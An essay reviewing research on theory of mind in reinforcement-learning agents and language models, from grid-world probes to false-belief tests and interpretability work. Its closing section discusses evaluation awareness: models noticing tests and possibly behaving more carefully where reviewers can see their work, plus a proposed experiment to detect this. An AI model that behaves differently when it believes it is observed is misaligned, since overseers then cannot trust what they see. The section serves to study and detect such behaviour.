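*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which agents had to cooperate by spreading out to cover different spots. Using a linear probe, the researchers could predict from one agent's network where the other agents would end up. But each agent had also developed favourite spots during training, which made it worse at adapting when the researchers replaced some of its partners with agents that always went to the same place. Aru and colleagues add that agents might solve this task from the starting positions alone, without inferring anyone's goal.

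### Does competition or cooperation work better?

The experiments above can't answer this question because they differ in much more than the reward. For example, Hanabi has no lines of sight, and the subordinate agent in Labash's experiment had no partner to cooperate with. It is also hard to find an experiment that trains identical agents either to compete or to cooperate in the same environment and then compares what they represent about another agent's view.

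Much recent work builds the ability to model others into agents instead of waiting for it to emerge. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave agents separate representations of their own beliefs and those of others. These agents cooperated better than agents without this feature, with fewer collisions and less duplicated work. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains part of an agent's network to identify what its partner intends, such as picking up an onion in a cooking game, by supplying the correct answers during training. In competitive settings, *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives an agent an explicit model of its opponent's beliefs, which it uses to influence the opponent. Such work can show that modelling others is useful, but not which pressure would lead an agent to do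 it without being designed to.

In a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Hedayatian and colleagues trained agents to cooperate with many different partners. Training with a more varied group made agents worse at cooperating with unfamiliar partners, although researchers had assumed it would make them better. Agents benefited more from partners that made it easier to learn to model others, without being told to, than from partners that simply behaved in many ways. "Cooperation" may therefore be too broad a description of a training pressure, since the outcome depends on what the partners are like.

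*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. An agent that knows which of two similar boxes contains money has to help or mislead another agent, depending on the relationship it has been assigned. As in the payoff illustration, the situation is the same in both cases. But the paper tests existing vision-language models, so it compares what they do when asked to help or deceive, not what they would learn from competitive or cooperative training.

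To compare competitive and cooperative training fairly, researchers could use the same grid world, network design and number of episodes for both. Half the agents would earn reward by taking food that the other agent can't see, and the rest by pointing out such food. Researchers would then keep most of each network fixed and retrain only its last layer on the opposite task. If competitive training had produced a general representation of what the other agent sees, the last layer would only need to learn a new response to it, and the agent should adapt much faster than one starting from random weights. If the network had learned only which food is safe to take, it might still adapt quickly, because in this simple world the same food is worth pointing out. The experiment would therefore need some food that the other agent can't see but that is unsafe for other reasons. This would be a version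 of Whiten's test, with one internal state guiding two different responses.

### A new barrier that the agent has only looked through itself

To rule out shortcuts, researchers need a held-out test, which uses situations that never occurred in training. Moving the walls is a good start. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024), for example, used grid worlds with up to 300 maps for training and ten separate maps for testing. But an agent that has learned how ordinary walls affect other agents' behaviour could apply the same rule wherever the walls are. A stricter test would adapt Heyes's goggles proposal, using a kind of barrier whose effect on others the agent has never observed:

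1. The agent learns to compete for food among ordinary walls and windows in many layouts, until it reliably takes only food that its rival can't see.
2. The researchers remove the rival and add red and blue barriers. Agents can see through one colour but not the other, and chance decides which colour this is for each agent. Some barriers have food behind them, so the agent has a reason to look.
3. The researchers stop adjusting the weights. They put the rival on one side of a new barrier and the food on the other. The agent stands at the end of the barrier, where it can see both without looking through it.
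4. They record how often the agent goes for the food with each colour of barrier.

An agent that applies its own experience to the rival should take food that is behind the opaque barrier and leave food that is behind the see-through one. An agent that treats both colours as opaque will always take the food, and one that treats both as see-through never will, so each will be right half the time. A preference for one colour won't help, because the colours are reversed for about half the agents. The agent can't learn during the test, since its weights are fixed and it gets no reward that it could remember and learn from.

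The number of agents matters more than the number of trials, because trials with the same network aren't independent evidence about the training. If ten agents with different random starting weights all took more food behind the opaque barrier, a two-tailed sign test would give p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002. If researchers needed more evidence, they could train more agents, whereas they can't simply add more Eurasian jays to a study.

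This design could give misleading results. The network in *Standoff* received a map that marked which squares were opaque. An agent with such a map could tell whether a barrier blocked the view without looking through it, so the new barriers wouldn't really be new to it. The agent might also forget how to compete while it explores alone, so the researchers would have to retest it with ordinary walls. They should also run some trials without a rival, in case the agent has simply learned to avoid one kind of barrier.

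A probe would make the test more informative. Researchers would train it to predict from the agent's internal state whether the rival sees the food, using only ordinary walls and windows, then apply it unchanged to the new barriers. If the probe's output depended on which colour the agent had been able to see through, the network would be using the same internal state for familiar and unfamiliar barriers. Researchers could run the same test on agents trained to cooperate, measuring whether they signal to their partner.

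An agent's failure would be hard to interpret, because nothing in the training described so far rewards it for connecting its own view with anyone else's. Researchers could add that reward by training the agent with dozens of other barriers and reserving the red and blue ones for the test. The agent would look through each training barrier alone before encountering it with a rival. An agent that passed would have learned a general link between what it can see through and what others can see through. It might still be tracking whether barriers are transparent rather than what others see, an objection Lurz and Perner raised to the original proposal. But the researchers would know which experience had produced the link, and they could remove parts of that experience to see which ones the agent needed.

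## Language models trained on human text

The agents in grid worlds and hide-and-seek learned from rewards. A language model instead starts by learning to predict text, most of it written by people who keep track of what others see and know.

### What predicting the next word rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pre-training. Suppose the collection contains this story:

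> Mina puts her ring in the blue box and goes out to the garden. Tom moves the ring to the red box. Mina comes back for her ring and opens the …

A human writer would almost certainly continue with "blue". The training program penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next:

```
Penalty = -ln(probability given to the next word)
```

A model that tracks only where the ring is might give "red" a probability of 90% and "blue" 10%, for a penalty of 2.30. A model that gives "blue" 90% gets a penalty of only 0.11. But always favouring the first box fails when Tom goes to fetch the ring instead, because the next word is then "red". One way to predict both versions well is to keep Mina's view separate from Tom's.

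As in the logical problem, however, a surface rule gives the same answer. The model could learn that when somebody leaves, an object moves and the person returns, the next place named is usually the old one. Small changes to the story separate the two methods:

| Change to the story | Box Mina should open | Box the rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blue | Blue |
| Mina watches Tom through the window | Red | Blue |
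| Tom tells Mina what he did | Red | Blue |
| Both boxes are made of glass | Red | Blue |

Writers probably have little reason to mention that somebody left and an object moved unless that person is about to make a mistake. If so, the rule of predicting a mistake whenever both events are mentioned will usually work, and pre-training gives the model only weak pressure to replace it.

### What later training could add

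After pre-training, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers and on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A good answer depends on what the reader already knows, so this training could reward the model for tracking the reader's perspective. But the model could also satisfy raters with a general habit, such as explaining everything.

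Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model can then list who was in the room at each point in a story, which makes it easier to apply whatever it learned from text. This training doesn't necessarily reward it for understanding other people, since many of the problems are in mathematics or programming.

### Stories with and without a witness

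*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early dispute about whether language models can track false beliefs. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief stories as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had found that GPT-3.5 often failed after small changes to such stories, such as making a mislabelled bag transparent. Developers have since replaced both models, but later tests still use Ullman's changes.

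*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download. In each of 192 passages, a character put an object somewhere and a second character moved it, either in front of the first or while the first was away. Each passage stopped just before naming a place, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new places.

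In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities reliably depended on whether the character had been present. The best models were right in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. One of the best had only been pre-trained, so predicting text can produce some sensitivity to what a character saw. The sample left out the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't show how strong this sensitivity can get.

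Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used the same passages to show how much the wording matters. They paid particular attention to OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and checked that the passages weren't in that data. Some passages ended with what the character "thinks", and others with the character going to get the object. The table converts their scores after pre-training into how often two of the models favoured the old place:

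| Model size and wording | Character was away | Character watched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 13 billion weights, "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 32 billion weights, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |
| 32 billion weights, "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |

A model that tracked the character's view perfectly would score 100% in the first column of percentages and 0% in the second. With "thinks", the smaller model favoured the old place almost regardless of whether the character had watched. It would have scored 94% on a test that used only false-belief stories, and that score would not have revealed the problem.

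People often use "thinks" for beliefs that are wrong, so the word is a clue that a character's belief is false. Trott and colleagues found that it biases people about as much as it biases a typical model. But what the character saw affected people's answers more than those of any model they tested.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also measured how the activity inside a smaller OLMo 2 model differed between the two wordings, then added this difference while the model processed passages without "thinks". This pushed its answers towards the old place whether or not the character had watched the move. The effect of "thinks" can therefore push the model towards the wrong answer even when the story makes clear that the character saw the move.

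The same team tested whether later training acts as a cooperative pressure. Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better overall, and the wording affected them less. Models trained to reason also did better overall, but the wording affected them more. However, the researchers measured only the probability of the next words, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning.

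Written reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) includes results from an earlier benchmark in which o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief questions. It apparently answered as if characters were wrong even when they weren't.

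### Glass containers and objects in plain view

De Haan's team wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that models could not rely on memorized versions of the published ones. They tested Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 Mini with reasoning, and Claude again without it. In one kind of story, a character looks at a see-through box with a misleading label. On these stories, Claude, GPT-5 and R1 got full marks with reasoning, and Claude got half marks without it.

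The models did much worse when somebody moved an object while the character was away. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 scored 50% and the other models scored zero. Every model scored zero when the object lay on top of something instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and called the story a "classic false belief task". The researchers counted this as wrong because Adu could see the flower as soon as he looked around.

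The team suggests that people solve such stories by picturing the scene, which is harder for a model to do through words. That may be right, but the expected answer is also debatable. Adu still has a false belief until he sees the flower, so some people might say he would go to the chest first. The team gives no human scores for these stories, so it isn't clear how many people would say this. Claude's reasoning is more revealing than its score, because its summary doesn't mention whether Adu could see the flower from the door.

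### Acting on what a teammate saw

A language model can correctly identify what a character believes and still fail to use this to predict what the character will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, identified characters' mental states correctly in 99.4% of cases but predicted their actions correctly in only 28.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised this to 63.2%, so part of its difficulty was in applying the mental states it had already identified.

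Predicting behaviour is still answering a question about somebody else. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, gave 28 models a game in which they had to act:

1. The model plays in a team of two against another team. It reads who puts objects into containers, who moves them, and who leaves or enters the room.
2. It learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point.
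3. The model can tell another player what is in a container, ask another player, or pass. Telling and asking cost half a point each.

If a teammate has to answer, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier cooperative illustration, so telling the teammate is worthwhile only when the teammate is wrong. Ackerman balanced the scenarios so that a model that always told the teammate would be correct half the time.

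Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. When they had to judge what a teammate knew, some newer models did about as well as the ten human players. With written reasoning, the best models made almost no mistakes. Claims that language models can't act on what others know are therefore out of date, at least for games described in words.

Ackerman also investigated why models failed when they answered without reasoning. In one set of scenarios, the teammate had left the room and held either a true or a false belief. The more capable models chose the right action in 64% of these scenarios. That rose to 97% when he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The models could follow the rules of the game, so their main difficulty was working out from the story what each player knew or believed.

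When asked directly what a teammate believed was in the container, capable models gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. This suggests they had tracked the belief after all, although a model that always named the old object would also have done well, because the questions covered only false beliefs. In the game, models without reasoning often told their teammate things he already knew. This could come from a habit of sharing information, which training on human feedback might encourage.

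Adding irrelevant events to the stories had no consistent effect on these models, but adding more changes to what a player knew or believed made them less accurate. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the models track knowledge. However, extra changes also make the stories less like the standard test. For example, the rule that anyone who leaves ends up with a false belief fails if somebody moves an object and then puts it back while the teammate is away. The lower accuracy could therefore reflect either limited memory or reliance on such a rule.

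The models did worst at judging their own knowledge. When a model's player had left the room while others stayed, the model should have asked its teammate what had happened. No model did this much better than chance without reasoning, though with reasoning some models did as well as people. The models tracked another player's missing knowledge better than their own, which is the opposite of what experience projection would predict. Text may encourage this difference, because stories usually tell readers about events that a character missed but rarely require readers to notice that they have missed something themselves.

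Other tests require a model to give somebody a particular belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could do this by planning and acting, which is closer to what a jay does when it hides food from a rival. In the false-belief tasks, its published statistics imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. GPT-5's result is strong evidence that a language model can use someone else's false belief in a plan, but it doesn't show how the model represents that belief.

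### Looking for a character's view inside the network

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two models with about seven billion weights each. Using linear probes, the researchers could separately read out what the main character believed and what the reader knew. We would expect this result if the models represented the two views separately, but, as with the grid-world agents, the models may not have used this information.

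Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, altered a language model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed. Their main experiments used Llama 3 70B and short stories in which two characters, say Bob and Carla, each fill an opaque container with a drink. Each story states whether each character can observe the other, and the model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob couldn't observe Carla, the right answer about what he believes her container holds is "unknown".

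The researchers found that the model handles these stories roughly as follows:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an internal label for its order in the story, and stores the labels of the character and container together with the drink.
2. When a question names a character and a container, it uses their labels to find the matching drink.
3. If the text says that Bob can observe Carla, it creates another label for this relation. It later uses that label to include what Carla did in its answer about Bob.

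To test the third step, they ran the model on two stories, one in which a character could observe the other character and one in which the character couldn't. They copied the model's activity at the sentence about visibility from the first run into the second. When they did this in layers 10 to 23, the model's answer tended to change from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen.

This is better evidence than a probe gives, because changing the internal state changed the model's answers about what the character knew. But the stories explicitly stated who could observe whom, so the model didn't have to infer that a window gives a view or that a closed door blocks one. The researchers also analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. The label may represent seeing, or it may only link the two names in a sentence containing "observe".

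Researchers could adapt Whiten's test by identifying the internal state using sentences about observing, then checking whether it also appears in stories with glass boxes, open doors or phone calls. They could also alter the state during Ackerman's game. If the same change affected both the model's answers about a teammate and whether it told that teammate something, the state would be acting as an intervening variable.

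### Noticing a test

Developers also watch a language model's behaviour when they test it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement-learning run. The model may be representing an evaluator who can see what it does, or it may only have learned to recognise the artificial style of test problems.

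Researchers have looked for evaluation awareness in the internal activity of language models, but their methods can detect cues in the prompt instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's activity when it is told it is talking to a real user with its activity when it is told it is talking to an AI evaluator. The difference might reflect a concept of being evaluated or only the change in wording. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models depend less on a prompt's format and more on its context. If so, reformatting a test would do less to remove their responses to it, though those responses could still depend on learned cues in the context.

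*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model built to produce a particular marker when a prompt seems to be an evaluation. Telling the model that it wasn't in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect. The difference could arise if the model has learned that developers can also evaluate a deployed system. But the first instruction also contains the word "evaluation", and the model may have responded to that word alone.

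A better test would keep the task the same and change what the evaluator can see. Researchers could give the model an ordinary description of the office, which mentions that reviewers will read its final report but not its working notes, or the reverse. If the model responds only to signs of a test, it should be equally careful in both. If it represents what the evaluator can see, it should be more careful in whichever one the reviewers will read.
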